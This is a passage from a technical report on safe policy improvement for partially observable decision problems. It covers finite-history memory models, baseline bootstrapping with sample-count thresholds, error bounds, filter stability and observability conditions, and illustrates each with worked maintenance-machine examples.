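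In long logs, the machine is fresh about half the times it is run, so running appears to yield an average reward of 0.5 and servicing 0. The finite-history model has only one state, and its best policy is to run the machine at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the model predicts a value of about 10 for this policy. Its true value is 1, compared with 5.25 for the baseline, because it gets a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards. Baseline bootstrapping does not help, because both actions have plenty of samples. If the baseline ran the machine 90% of the time instead, running would appear to yield only about 0.1.

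The baseline here chooses actions at random, so unlike in the corridor, the logged action is not evidence about the hidden state. The estimates are accurate for the mixture of fresh and worn machines in the logs, but the new policy changes that mixture.

A longer window of observations would not help either, since every observation is the same. For this machine, the memory has to contain the last action. Histories include actions, but the formula (|Z| + 1)^k counts only observations, and the controllers in Simão and colleagues' experiments store only the last few observations.

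### What the condition secures

Sinha and Mahajan's requirements for a memory state amount to the same condition when applied to pairs of node and observation. For every history, the pair must determine the expected reward of each action and the probability of each next observation. The next pair then follows from the update rule. They prove that an agent with such a memory can do as well as one that uses the full history.

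The guarantee in safe policy improvement compares the baseline with a new policy, and neither has to be optimal, so a result about optimal policies is not enough. The finite-history model must give the correct performance of both policies. Under the condition, it does so for every policy that chooses its actions from the node and observation, because the pairs then form an ordinary MDP whose probabilities are the same under all such policies. The standard form of bisimilarity would be too weak here, because a policy may act differently in two pairs from the same class. The model therefore has to predict how often each pair occurs, not just each class.

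Suilen's thesis keeps the earlier paper's assumption and proof. In the proof, Suilen argues that the quotient is equivalent to the POMDP and applies the result to node-observation pairs, without requiring the baseline's nodes to match the classes. The guarantee therefore holds for baselines whose memory meets the condition, but Assumption 1 alone does not establish that a given baseline meets it.

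An analyst can find some violations in the logs by dividing the visits to a pair according to an earlier event and comparing the outcomes. For the machine, dividing them by the last action shows that running yields a reward of 1 after a service and 0 after a run. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the analyst may not have tried the relevant event, or the baseline may have seldom produced it.

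Once the analyst knows what information is missing, they can add it to the new policy's memory. If they replay the machine's logs with a second node that records whether the last action was a run, the estimates are correct for both actions in both conditions. With enough data, the new policy will alternate between running and servicing, which raises the value from 5.25 to about 10.3. The right memory is easy to find in this example. For the general case, Suilen proposes learning the memory structure from data as future work.

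## The algorithm and the bound on how much performance can be lost

If all histories that lead to the same node and observation have the same future, the pairs of node and observation form an ordinary MDP. Baseline bootstrapping can then run on these pairs almost unchanged, which is the method of Simão and colleagues. Its inputs are the logs, the baseline controller ⟨𝒩, n⁰, ψ, η⟩, the discount factor γ and a count threshold N∧. It doesn't require the hidden states, or even their number.

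### The steps

1. Replay the update rule η through each logged run, starting from n⁰, and write the memory node n_t next to each observation z_t. If the system recorded its nodes, use those instead.
2. For each triple of node, observation and action, count the samples, #(⟨n, z⟩, a). Also count how often each next pair ⟨n′, z′⟩ followed.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies and the rewards by their averages, as in a fully observed MDP. These estimates form the model M̃.
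4. Put every triple with #(⟨n, z⟩, a) ≤ N∧ into the set U of rare triples.
5. Run policy iteration on M̃, starting from the baseline. In each round, compute the value of every action at every pair under the current policy. Then let each rare action keep its baseline probability ψ(a | n, z), and give all the remaining probability at that pair to the well-sampled action with the highest value. Stop when a round changes nothing.
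6. Return the controller ⟨𝒩, n⁰, ψ′, η⟩, where ψ′ contains the action probabilities of the final policy.

Laroche and colleagues prove that step 5 finds the policy with the highest performance in M̃ among those that copy the baseline on the rare triples.

A triple that never occurs in the log has no observed frequencies, so the programmer has to choose a value for it. When Laroche and colleagues optimized a model without any constraint, starting from the highest possible value gave very poor results because the computed policies favored untried actions. They used the lowest possible value, −V_max, instead.

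The operator may also know how the baseline updates its memory but not its exact action probabilities. For fully observed environments, Galesloot and colleagues note that the learner can estimate the baseline from the dataset. The same approach should work here once step 1 has given the nodes, because the learner can then estimate ψ(a | n, z) as a frequency in the dataset.

The algorithm can improve on the baseline only if the baseline varies its actions. If a maintenance schedule always takes the same action at each node and observation, the log contains no samples of the alternatives. The alternatives therefore all count as rare, and because their baseline probability is 0, the algorithm returns the schedule unchanged. Simão and colleagues give their test baselines some randomness for this reason.

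### One improvement step

Suppose a machine's maintenance follows a four-week cycle, and the memory node is the current week of the cycle. Each week the operator sees whether the output is normal or defective, then runs the machine, services it or replaces a part. This gives four nodes, two observations and three actions. No week's reward exceeds 0.05 in absolute value, so with γ = 0.95 the limit V_max is 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1.

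The pair "week 3, defective output" occurs 100 times in the logs, which is above the count threshold of 20. The current policy is still the baseline, and its estimated value from week 4 onward is 0.60 if that week's output is normal and 0.40 if it is defective.

| Action | Samples | Normal next week | Defective next week | Average reward | Estimated value | Baseline probability | New probability |
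|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 60 | 12 | 48 | 0.02 | 0.438 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Service | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0.513 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Replace | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.540 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Normal output followed 21 of the 30 services, a frequency of 0.7. The estimated value of servicing is therefore 0 + 0.95 × (0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40) = 0.513. The other two values are calculated the same way.

Replacement has the highest estimated value but only ten samples, so it keeps its probability of 0.1. The remaining 0.9 goes to servicing, the better of the two well-sampled actions. This raises the estimated value of the pair from 0.471 to 0.516.

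The caution about replacement is reasonable. Normal output followed all ten replacements, so the model's estimated chance of success is 100%. If the true chance were 80%, ten successes in a row would still occur about one time in nine, and the value of replacement would be only 0.502, which is lower than the value of servicing.

The algorithm makes the same kind of change at the other seven pairs. It then recomputes all the values, including the 0.60 and 0.40 for week 4, and begins the next round.

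### From counts to errors in the model

The guarantee depends on how far the estimated probabilities can be from the true ones. The proof measures this by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes x,

‖P − P̃‖₁ = Σ_x |P(x) − P̃(x)|.

The L1 distance between two probability distributions lies between 0 and 2. With two possible outcomes, a distance of 0.5 means each estimated probability is off by 0.25.

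Simão and colleagues start from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For a distribution over n outcomes and an estimate from m independent samples,

Pr( ‖P − P̃‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2ⁿ − 2) e^(−mε²/2).

The factor 2ⁿ − 2 is the number of possible sets of outcomes, leaving out the empty set and the full one. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the estimate understates the probability of any of these sets. For each set, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a proportion, limits the chance that the estimate understates its probability by ε/2 or more to e^(−mε²/2). Adding up these chances gives the formula.

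Servicing in week 3 with defective output has two possible outcomes and 30 samples, so the chance that the estimate of 0.7 is off by 0.25 or more is at most 2e^(−3.75), or about 0.047.

However, the guarantee needs all the well-sampled triples to have good estimates at the same time. The union bound says that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. There are |𝒩 × Z| |A| triples, and each well-sampled one has more than N∧ samples, so the probability that any of them has an error of ε or more is at most

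|𝒩 × Z| |A| (2^|Z| − 2) e^(−N∧ε²/2).

Setting this to δ and solving for ε gives the model error that the guarantee has to allow for. Simão and colleagues use a slightly larger value,

ε = √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2 |𝒩 × Z| |A| 2^|Z| / δ ) ),

which has 2 · 2^|Z| in place of 2^|Z| − 2. The extra room turns out to be useful. The next step of the proof also requires the estimated rewards to be within εR_max of the true ones, which Simão and colleagues do not discuss. By Hoeffding's inequality, this fails for a given triple with probability at most 2e^(−N∧ε²/2), and the larger expression has room for that too.

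The four-week machine has 24 triples. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ε = 0.91, so the estimated probability of normal output could be off by as much as 0.45.

### Why the exponent is the number of observations

In the bound for fully observed environments, the exponent is the number of states |S|, because an action might lead to any of them. Each state of the finite-history model is a pair of a node and an observation, but the learner can compute the next node, η(n, z, a), in advance. Only the next observation is uncertain, so each transition has at most |Z| possible outcomes. Weissman's inequality therefore gives an exponent of |Z| instead of the full number of states, |𝒩 × Z|.

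Using the number of observations as the exponent, instead of the number of node-observation pairs, makes little difference for the four-week machine, which has two observations and eight pairs, but it makes a large difference for larger controllers. The controller that stores the last four observations in the corridor has 1,296 nodes and five possible observations, so it has 6,480 pairs. With three actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 4,505 if the exponent is the number of pairs and about 17 if it is the number of observations. The required number of samples is proportional to this logarithm, so it falls by a factor of about 265.

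### From errors in the model to lost performance

Next, the proof has to turn an error in the model into an error in the estimated performance of a policy. If all estimates are within ε, a wrong reward changes the estimated value by at most εR_max at each step. Wrong transition probabilities change it by at most εV_max, because they shift probability between futures whose values do not exceed V_max in size. (V_max therefore has to limit the value from every pair, not only from the start.) Adding up these errors over all future steps, with discounting, multiplies them by at most 1/(1 − γ). Laroche and colleagues allow for a reward error as large as εV_max and obtain

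|ρ(π, M∗) − ρ(π, M̃)| ≤ 2εV_max / (1 − γ)

for every policy π that copies the baseline on the rare triples. They suspect that half this amount would be enough but leave the proof open.

The inequality applies both to the new policy and to the baseline. In the worst case, the new policy is worse than its estimate by the full amount and the baseline is better than its estimate by the same amount. So

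ρ(π_I, M∗) − ρ(π_β, M∗) ≥ ρ(π_I, M̃) − ρ(π_β, M̃) − 4εV_max / (1 − γ).

Inserting the formula for ε gives the admissible loss,

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2 |𝒩 × Z| |A| 2^|Z| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π_I, M̃) − ρ(π_β, M̃) ].

The expression before the brackets is the error term. The brackets contain the estimated gain, which is how much better the new policy performs than the baseline in the model. This gain is never negative, because the algorithm can choose the baseline itself. A larger estimated gain makes ζ smaller. If the gain exceeded the error term, ζ would be negative and the bound would guarantee an improvement in the true environment.

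The analyst only learns the estimated gain after running the algorithm. To plan ahead how much data to collect, Wienhöft and colleagues set it to zero and solve for the threshold. For the finite-history model, this gives

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · ln( 2 |𝒩 × Z| |A| 2^|Z| / δ ).

The corresponding formula for optimizing a whole model without bootstrapping has 8 instead of 32. Bootstrapping therefore requires four times as many samples, but only for the actions whose probabilities the algorithm may change.

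### Rare actions in the proof

The limit ε applies only to well-sampled triples. The estimates for rare triples may be completely wrong, and a policy can pass through many of them in a single run. Laroche and colleagues deal with this by grouping several steps into an "option", which counts as one decision. An option starts with a well-sampled action, then follows the baseline as long as the baseline picks rare actions, and ends when a well-sampled action is due.

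All the policies the algorithm can choose from behave identically within an option and differ only in which options they start. The baseline generated the logs, so the logs contain more than N∧ examples of each option, including whatever happened during the rare actions. The proof therefore requires data from the baseline.

But this also means the proof must account for where whole options end, and an option can end at more than |Z| different pairs. Suppose the operator of the four-week machine services it in week 3 and then makes a rare replacement in week 4. The option that began with the service ends in week 1 at the earliest, while other options that begin with the same service end in week 4. Together, these options can end at four or more pairs, although there are only two observations.

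Simão and colleagues derive their ε for single steps, then insert it into the final inequality of Laroche and colleagues' proof without discussing options. If the baseline never takes a rare action, every option lasts one step and the exponent |Z| is correct. If the baseline does take rare actions, the argument supports only the larger exponent |𝒩 × Z|, which allows an option to end at any pair. The bound with this larger exponent is Laroche and colleagues' original theorem applied to the finite-history model.

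### Infinitely many histories and dependent samples

Simão and colleagues first state their bound for the history MDP, with the number of histories |ℋ| in place of |𝒩 × Z|. If there are infinitely many histories, the logarithm is infinite, and so is ζ, so the theorem puts no limit on how much performance can be lost.

A limit on the length of a run makes the number finite but still enormous. With two observations, three actions and at most 300 steps, the limit in Simão and colleagues' experiments, the logarithm is about 543. The error term for a threshold of 20 is then about 590, in a problem where V_max is 1. The proof would also need more than N∧ samples of each history, while the algorithm counts samples of each pair. Under Assumption 1, Simão and colleagues transfer the bound to the finite model. The derivation above doesn't need this step because it used the pairs from the start.

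Weissman's inequality also assumes that the samples for a triple are independent draws from the same distribution, but the samples in a log come one after another from the same runs. This is not a problem if the finite-history model is exact, because the next observation then has the same distribution on every visit to the triple, whatever happened earlier. Otherwise, the samples may depend on one another, and their distribution may change when the policy does.

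The guarantee can then be badly wrong. For the earlier machine that always looks the same, the estimated gain from running it at every step is about 5. As the log grows, the error term approaches 0 and ζ approaches −5, so the guaranteed improvement is nearly 5, but performance actually falls by 4.25.

### The bound in numbers

Even when its assumptions hold, the bound is of little practical use at ordinary sample sizes. The four-week machine is a very small problem, with 4 nodes, 2 observations, 3 actions, V_max = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. For δ = 0.05, the error term depends on the threshold as follows:

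| Count threshold N∧ | Allowed model error ε | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.82 | 145 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 73 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 10.3 |
| 26,400 | 0.025 | 2 |
| 10.6 million | 0.00125 | 0.1 |

All values in this problem lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can be worse than another by more than 2. At a threshold of 20, the error term allows a loss of 73, and subtracting the estimated gain reduces this by at most 2. Even with the largest possible gain, ζ stays above 2 until the threshold reaches about 6,600. Below that threshold, every policy satisfies the guarantee.

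An error term of 0.1 requires about 10.6 million samples of each triple. The algorithm can only move probability between actions if at least two of them are well-sampled at the same pair, so changing the policy at a single pair would take more than 21 million samples from that pair. Each pair belongs to one week of the four-week cycle, so it occurs at most once every four weeks. Collecting the samples would take at least 84 million logged weeks, which is about 1.6 million years for one machine or 1,600 years for a thousand identical machines.

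These figures use the exponent |Z|. With the exponent |𝒩 × Z|, which the proof requires if the baseline takes rare actions, the error term at a threshold of 20 rises from 73 to 89, and the number of samples needed for an error term of 0.1 rises to 15.9 million.

Accepting less certainty barely reduces the error term. At a threshold of 20, it would still be 62 if the operator tolerated a failure probability of 50% instead of 5%. The numbers are large mainly because of the factor 4V_max/(1 − γ), which equals 80 here. The required number of samples grows with the square of this factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same V_max, the factor would be 400, and 25 times as many samples would be needed.

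The bound is also much looser than necessary for many policies. It assumes that the estimates are wrong by the full ε at every step, always in the most harmful direction. It also treats the errors for the new policy and the baseline as unrelated, although the two policies may agree almost everywhere. For example, if every triple is rare, the algorithm returns the baseline and the true loss is 0, but the formula still gives 73 at a threshold of 20 because it doesn't account for how much of the policy has changed.

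Simão and colleagues tried count thresholds from 5 to 100. For a problem like the four-week machine, with the same discount factor, these thresholds give error terms between 32.5 and 145. With errors this large, the formula cannot show that a policy is safe. The threshold still makes the algorithm more cautious and may prevent many bad changes in practice, but only tests can show how well it prevents them.

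Engelen and colleagues report similar margins for fully observed problems, using a tighter bound. At a threshold of 200 and δ = 0.05, they calculate a ζ of about 2,895 for Taxi, a standard test problem, and 41.4 for a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. Raising the threshold to 1,000 lowers ζ for rock-paper-scissors to 19.1, roughly as expected when the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In their experiments, some of the new policies did worse than the baseline, but always by less than ζ. This is weak evidence that the method is safe, because the margins are so wide.

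### Tighter bounds from fully observed models

Some later improvements for fully observed environments could also apply to the finite-history model, since it is an ordinary MDP when it is exact. Wienhöft and colleagues replace each transition with many possible outcomes with a chain of two-outcome steps. The number of samples required then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. They also derive a tighter bound on the error in estimating each two-outcome probability. Both changes affect only the proof, so the algorithm stays the same.

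The four-week machine has only two observations, so its transitions already have two outcomes. The sharper limit lowers the required sample count from 10.6 million to about 9.9 million. For a fully observed model with 100 states, Wienhöft and colleagues still need more than 10 million samples per state-action pair, which they call infeasible in practice. Their proof also gives each option the transition probabilities of its first action alone, so it has the same gap when the baseline takes rare actions.

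Engelen and colleagues increase the number of usable samples instead. If an analyst knows that several state-action pairs have the same transition probabilities, the algorithm can count their samples together. On the four-week machine, replacing the part might have the same effect in every week, so the analyst could combine the replacements from all four nodes. In a POMDP, the transition probabilities between pairs depend both on the probabilities for each hidden state and on how likely each hidden state is at each pair. The analyst has to know that these combined probabilities are equal, not just that two hidden states share a probability, such as the chance that a part fails.

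## What must be observable for a short memory to suffice

The finite-history model is exact only if all histories that lead to the same node and observation have the same future. Real environments rarely meet this condition, but a short memory is nearly sufficient under several looser ones, which require either that observations carry enough information about the hidden state or that old information soon becomes irrelevant. The model is then slightly wrong, so the guarantee has to allow for the error.

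### Information states, exact and approximate

Write x for what a policy remembers after history h. In the finite-history model, x is a pair of memory node and observation. An information state is a summary x with two properties:

- It determines the expected reward of every action: R_H(h, a) = R(x, a).
- It determines the probabilities of its own next value: Pr(x′ | h, a) = P(x′ | x, a).

Sinha and Mahajan's requirements for a memory state have this form. The belief is always an information state, but in the tiger problem no fixed window of recent observations is one.

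An information state can group histories more coarsely than strong bisimilarity does, because it doesn't have to predict every observation. Suppose a lamp on the machine blinks in a pattern unrelated to wear. Two histories that imply different future blinking are not strongly bisimilar, but they can still share an information state.

An approximate information state has both properties up to an error. For every history and action,

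|R_H(h, a) − R(x, a)| ≤ ε_r and ½ Σ_x′ |Pr(x′ | h, a) − P(x′ | x, a)| ≤ ε_p.

The second expression is the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance and lies between 0 and 1. In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025), Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant credit the idea to a 2019 paper by Subramanian and Mahajan.

The two error terms limit how far the model can misjudge a policy. Let D be the largest difference, over all histories, between a policy's true value and its value in the model. The immediate reward is off by at most ε_r. The model also moves at most ε_p of the probability between futures whose values differ by at most 2V_max, and its values for those futures are off by at most D. So D ≤ ε_r + γ(2ε_p V_max + D), which gives

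D ≤ (ε_r + 2γ ε_p V_max) / (1 − γ).

This holds for every policy that chooses its actions from x. For the earlier machine that always looks the same, the one-state model's expected reward for running is off by 0.5, so ε_r = 0.5, and ε_p = 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 10. For the policy of always running the machine, the model's value estimate is in fact 9 too high.

### Filter stability

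A window of recent observations and actions is an approximate information state if the filter, the rule for updating beliefs, is stable. A filter is stable if beliefs that start from different priors converge as they are updated with the same observations and actions.

Suppose a machine has two hidden conditions, good and bad. Each week it switches condition with probability 0.3, whatever the operator does, and a gauge then shows the correct condition 80% of the time. One operator starts certain that the machine is good and another that it is bad. If the gauge reads "good" three weeks in a row, their probabilities for "good" are 0.90 and 0.63 after the first week, 0.89 and 0.83 after the second, and 0.88 and 0.87 after the third. On this machine, every update shrinks the total variation distance between two beliefs to at most 44% of its previous size.

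Now suppose that the belief after any history lies within a distance d of the belief that the model assigns to its window, and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. Then ε_r is at most 2d and ε_p at most d. Inserting these values, with V_max = 1/(1 − γ), gives

D ≤ 2d / (1 − γ)².

With a stable filter, d shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, describe two main ways the filter can be stable. Either the hidden state changes so randomly that its distant past stops mattering, or the observations are informative enough for the filter to find the true state from any starting point. They prove that Q-learning on a window converges under mild conditions, and that its result is close to optimal if the filter is stable.

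Stability can hold at every step or only on average. Anjarlekar and colleagues assume that it holds at every step, so that each update shrinks the distance between any two beliefs by at least a factor of 1 − ρ, whatever the observation. (Here ρ is a rate, unrelated to the performance ρ(π, M).) This assumption can fail when sensors are accurate. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives an example in which a surprising observation increases the distance between two beliefs.

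In this example, the sensor is right 90% of the time. One belief gives the second of two states a probability of 0.01, and the other gives it 0.5. If the sensor then indicates the second state, these probabilities rise to 0.08 and 0.9, so the distance between the beliefs grows from 0.49 to 0.82. But under the first belief, this reading has only an 11% chance of occurring. The more likely reading reduces the distance to 0.10. Averaged over both readings under the first belief, the distance falls from 0.49 to 0.18.

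### Observability and the window it implies

Golowich and colleagues prove stability on average from a condition on the observations alone. They call it γ-observability, but since γ is already the discount factor, the constant here is ω. For any two beliefs b and b′, the predicted distributions of the observation, Ob and Ob′, must satisfy

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ ω ‖b − b′‖₁.

Different beliefs must therefore predict different observations. A sensor that shows the true state with probability ω and a random state otherwise meets the condition exactly. The gauge is such a sensor, with ω = 0.6. Some analyses of offline evaluation use related conditions, under which observations reveal the hidden state.

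The condition places no restriction on how the state changes. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an engineer can often add better sensors but can seldom change a system's dynamics. The condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. It is also stronger than requiring any two states to look different, because mixtures of states can still look alike. For example, suppose one state produces readings 1 and 2 equally often, a second 3 and 4, a third 1 and 3, and a fourth 2 and 4. An even mixture of the first two states looks the same as an even mixture of the last two, because both produce all four readings equally often.

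The corridor with the cue fails the observability condition because a blank stretch looks the same whichever side has the reward. Observability is sufficient for a window of recent steps to work, but other kinds of memory can succeed without it, as a controller with three nodes does in this corridor.

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the true belief b with a belief b′ that starts from a uniform prior at the beginning of the window. The divergence is 0 when the two are equal. A state transition cannot increase it, because the transition applies the same random change to both beliefs. An observation reduces it, on average, by the divergence between the two predicted distributions of that observation. Observability makes this reduction at least (ω²/2) ‖b − b′‖₁². The reduction is very small when the beliefs are already close, so this argument alone gives only slow convergence.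 Golowich and colleagues obtain exponential convergence by tracking other functions of the difference between the beliefs, such as the square root of the divergence.

They derive two window lengths. For an average L1 distance of at most ε, either of these is enough, where C is a constant:

- t ≥ C ω⁻⁴ ln(|S| / ε)
- t ≥ C ω⁻² ln(|S| / ε) · ln(ln|S| / ε)

These formulas describe how the window grows but are of little use for choosing its length. With the constants in the proof of the second formula, the gauge would need a window of about 640,000 weeks for an average distance of 0.1. Four weeks are in fact enough, because each update shrinks the distance to at most 44% of its previous value. The theorem's window is so much longer partly because the theorem must also cover machines that never change condition.

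For such machines, the dependence on ω is unavoidable. Golowich and colleagues consider a state that never changes and a sensor that is correct with probability ½ + ω. The average error of the belief computed from a window of length t shrinks no faster than about exp(−16ω²t), so halving ω can require a window four times as long.

Because the window grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, a planner that knows the model can list all windows and solve the resulting finite problem. For a problem with H steps, this takes quasipolynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Golowich and colleagues also showed that no algorithm could do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, was true. In October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof,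 which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The optimality result therefore no longer rules out a much faster algorithm, but the planning algorithm and the window lengths are unaffected because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

Their result that planning is hard when only pairs of states look different depends on the same hypothesis. But its proof turns a logic formula into a planning problem of polynomial size, so it still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP.

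### Estimating a window model from one run

An offline learner has to estimate the window model from data that the model didn't generate. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) analyze this mismatch in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*. They aim to estimate a "superstate MDP", whose states are windows of up to m observations and the actions between them. Its transition probabilities use the belief that an agent would have if the process had started at the beginning of the window. In the POMDP, the next observation depends on the whole history, so counting what follows a window gives an average over all the histories that ended in it.

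Their algorithm takes random actions, each with equal probability, for T steps in a single run. It estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies and then solves the estimated model. The analysis rests on two assumptions:

- Every action leads from every hidden state to every hidden state with probability at least α > 0.
- Every hidden state produces every observation with probability at least β > 0.

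The first assumption is hard to meet in maintenance problems because it requires that replacing a worn part sometimes leaves it worn, and that running a worn machine sometimes repairs it. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that it would be enough for the assumption to hold over several steps.

The two assumptions imply filter stability at every step, with ρ = |S|αβ. For histories that share a window, the probabilities of the next observation are then within (1 − ρ)^(m−1) of the superstate MDP's. Any average of these probabilities over those histories is within the same bound, so the learner doesn't need to know how often each history occurred.

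Successive windows overlap, so their samples are not independent. Jordan and Kamgarpour use an inequality that Kontorovich and Ramanan derived for dependent data. It applies because changing one entry in the log affects at most m + 1 windows, and because the hidden state forgets its past at a rate that depends on α. If each estimated probability may be off by ε, the run needs a length of

T ≥ [32 (2 + ε)² |A|^(2m) (m + 1)² / (α² |S|² β^(2m) ε²)] · ln( 48 |A|^(2m+1) |Z|^(2m) / δ ).

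The factor (|A|/β)^(2m) is there because the least common windows may occur with a frequency of only (β/|A|)^m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy then falls short of the optimal one by at most

3ε / (1 − γ)² + 4(1 − ρ)^(m−1) / (1 − γ)².

The first term is the estimation error. It appears to lack a factor for the number of observations, because ε limits each probability separately and the errors can add up. The second term is the approximation error, which depends only on the window and the environment.

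For a fixed window, T grows as 1/ε², the same rate as in a fully observed MDP. According to Jordan and Kamgarpour, earlier analyses gave 1/ε⁴. But ε must be at least 2(1 − ρ)^(m−1), so higher accuracy eventually requires a longer window, and each step added to the window multiplies T by about (|A|/β)².

### The formula in numbers

The machine with the gauge has |S| = 2, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, so ρ = 0.12. With a discount factor of 0.9, the approximation error is 400 × 0.88^(m−1). To bring it down to 0.1, the window must satisfy

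m − 1 ≥ ln(4,000) / −ln(0.88) ≈ 64.9,

which means 66 steps. All values lie between −10 and 10, so no loss can exceed 20, and the formula only falls below 20 at a window of 25 steps.

If the operator has two actions, there are 2¹³¹ windows of 66 steps, or about 3 × 10³⁹. With δ = 0.05 and the smallest ε that the theorem allows, the run would need about 10¹⁴⁷ steps. If the window grows with the accuracy, T rises roughly as the 38th power of the inverse error, so halving the error takes more than 270 billion times as much data.

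Much of this length comes from the proof. At the machine's actual rate of 44% per update, the same approximation formula gives a window of 12 steps, which still leaves about 8.4 million possible windows.

Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a small problem called Probe, in which a hidden state switches between two values with probability 0.05 per step. The agent can either probe the state, which gives the correct reading 97.5% of the time, or take one of two actions whose reward depends on the latest reading. For windows of one to five steps, the learned policies approached the best value for their window length once the run was long enough, and that value was higher for longer windows. The theorem cannot explain this success because ρ is only 0.0025 in Probe, so the approximation error exceeds the largest possible loss at all five lengths.

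### Noisy observations and informative ones

The assumption about β requires noisy observations, while observability requires informative ones. For a gauge with two readings that is right with probability q, β is 1 − q and ω is 2q − 1, so a more accurate gauge lowers β and raises ω. The table gives the window that Jordan and Kamgarpour's formula requires for an approximation error of 0.1, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 as before.

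| Gauge accuracy | β | ω | Required window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 66 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 274 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | no finite length |

The last row makes no sense as advice, because a perfect gauge shows the state and makes memory unnecessary. Golowich and colleagues likewise describe an earlier noise condition as the opposite of observability.

The proof that noise produces stability also has an error. Jordan and Kamgarpour's assumptions put a minimum on every probability in an updated belief, but this does not force two beliefs closer together at each step. Probe is a counterexample. The probability of state 1 is 0.025 after one probe has pointed to state 2, and 0.002 after two have. If the next probe points to state 1, these probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.68, so the distance between the beliefs grows from 0.023 to 0.072.

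A standard argument about hidden Markov models repairs the result. Given the actions and observations in a window, the hidden states still form a Markov chain. Because every original transition probability is at least α, the chain's next-state distributions from any two states overlap by at least α. After m − 1 steps, the influence of the starting state is at most (1 − α)^(m−1). The theorem therefore holds with α in place of ρ.

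This rate does not depend on β, so the gauge machine needs a window of 25 steps at every accuracy in the table. The sample bound still requires noise, because noise ensures that every window occurs. At 80% accuracy and a window of 25, the bound is about 10⁶⁴ steps.

### Larger models and weaker assumptions

A table with an entry for every window soon becomes too large, so Anjarlekar and colleagues instead estimate values with linear functions of the window's features. They learn these functions by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate toward the reward received plus the estimated value of the next step. They show that standard policy optimization works approximately on windows even though the data come from the POMDP. Their approximation error also shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer, and their bound holds in the worst case, whereas Kara and Yüksel's holds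 on average.

*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to neural networks under a weaker stability assumption. Two histories with the same last ℓ actions and observations must lead to beliefs within (1 − ρ)^ℓ of each other, but a single update may move beliefs further apart. By the repaired argument above, Probe satisfies this assumption with ρ = 0.05, although it violates the one that Anjarlekar and colleagues make. Huang and colleagues show that if rewards are at most r_max in absolute value, the optimal values of the POMDP and the window model differ by at most 2r_max(1 − ρ)^ℓ / (1 − γ)².

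None of these learning results applies directly to the log of an existing baseline. Jordan and Kamgarpour's result requires random actions, and Huang and colleagues collect a new run with every policy they evaluate. A baseline that rarely takes some action will produce few windows containing that action.

### What approximation does to the guarantee

The following argument is original to this report. Let M̄ be the finite model and M∗ the true environment. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance in M̄ is at most ζ below the baseline's. Suppose also that M̄ misjudges each of the two policies by at most b. Then, with the same probability,

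ρ(π_I, M∗) ≥ ρ(π_I, M̄) − b ≥ ρ(π_β, M̄) − ζ − b ≥ ρ(π_β, M∗) − ζ − 2b.

The admissible loss becomes ζ + 2b. In the worst case, the model overrates the new policy and underrates the baseline.

For the machine that always looks the same, ζ approaches −5 as the log grows. The model overestimates the new policy's performance by 9 and underestimates the baseline's by 0.25. Adding these two errors to ζ gives 4.25, the amount by which performance falls.

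More data reduce the error term in ζ but leave b unchanged. Reducing b requires a better memory, which spreads the data over more cases. On the gauge machine with two actions, each step added to the memory multiplies the number of windows by four. If the log covers the windows evenly, each one gets about a quarter as many samples as before and the error term in ζ doubles, while the limit on b falls by more than half.

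The derivation of D shows that if beliefs after histories with the same window differ by at most d, then b is at most 2d/(1 − γ)². The additional loss 2b is then at most 4d/(1 − γ)², which matches the approximation error in Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem, so the window lengths calculated for the gauge machine also keep 2b below 0.1. However, the baseline must be able to run in the model. If its memory reaches back further than the window, each state of the model must include the baseline's node as well as the window.

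Safe policy improvement needs a bound for the baseline and for every policy that the algorithm might return, because the choice among those policies depends on the data. A bound on the optimal value alone, such as Huang and colleagues', does not supply b for the baseline. A model can correctly predict that the best policy earns 10 and still predict 8 for a baseline that earns 5. Jordan and Kamgarpour's proof also limits the error for the policy that their algorithm learns, but it does not involve a baseline.

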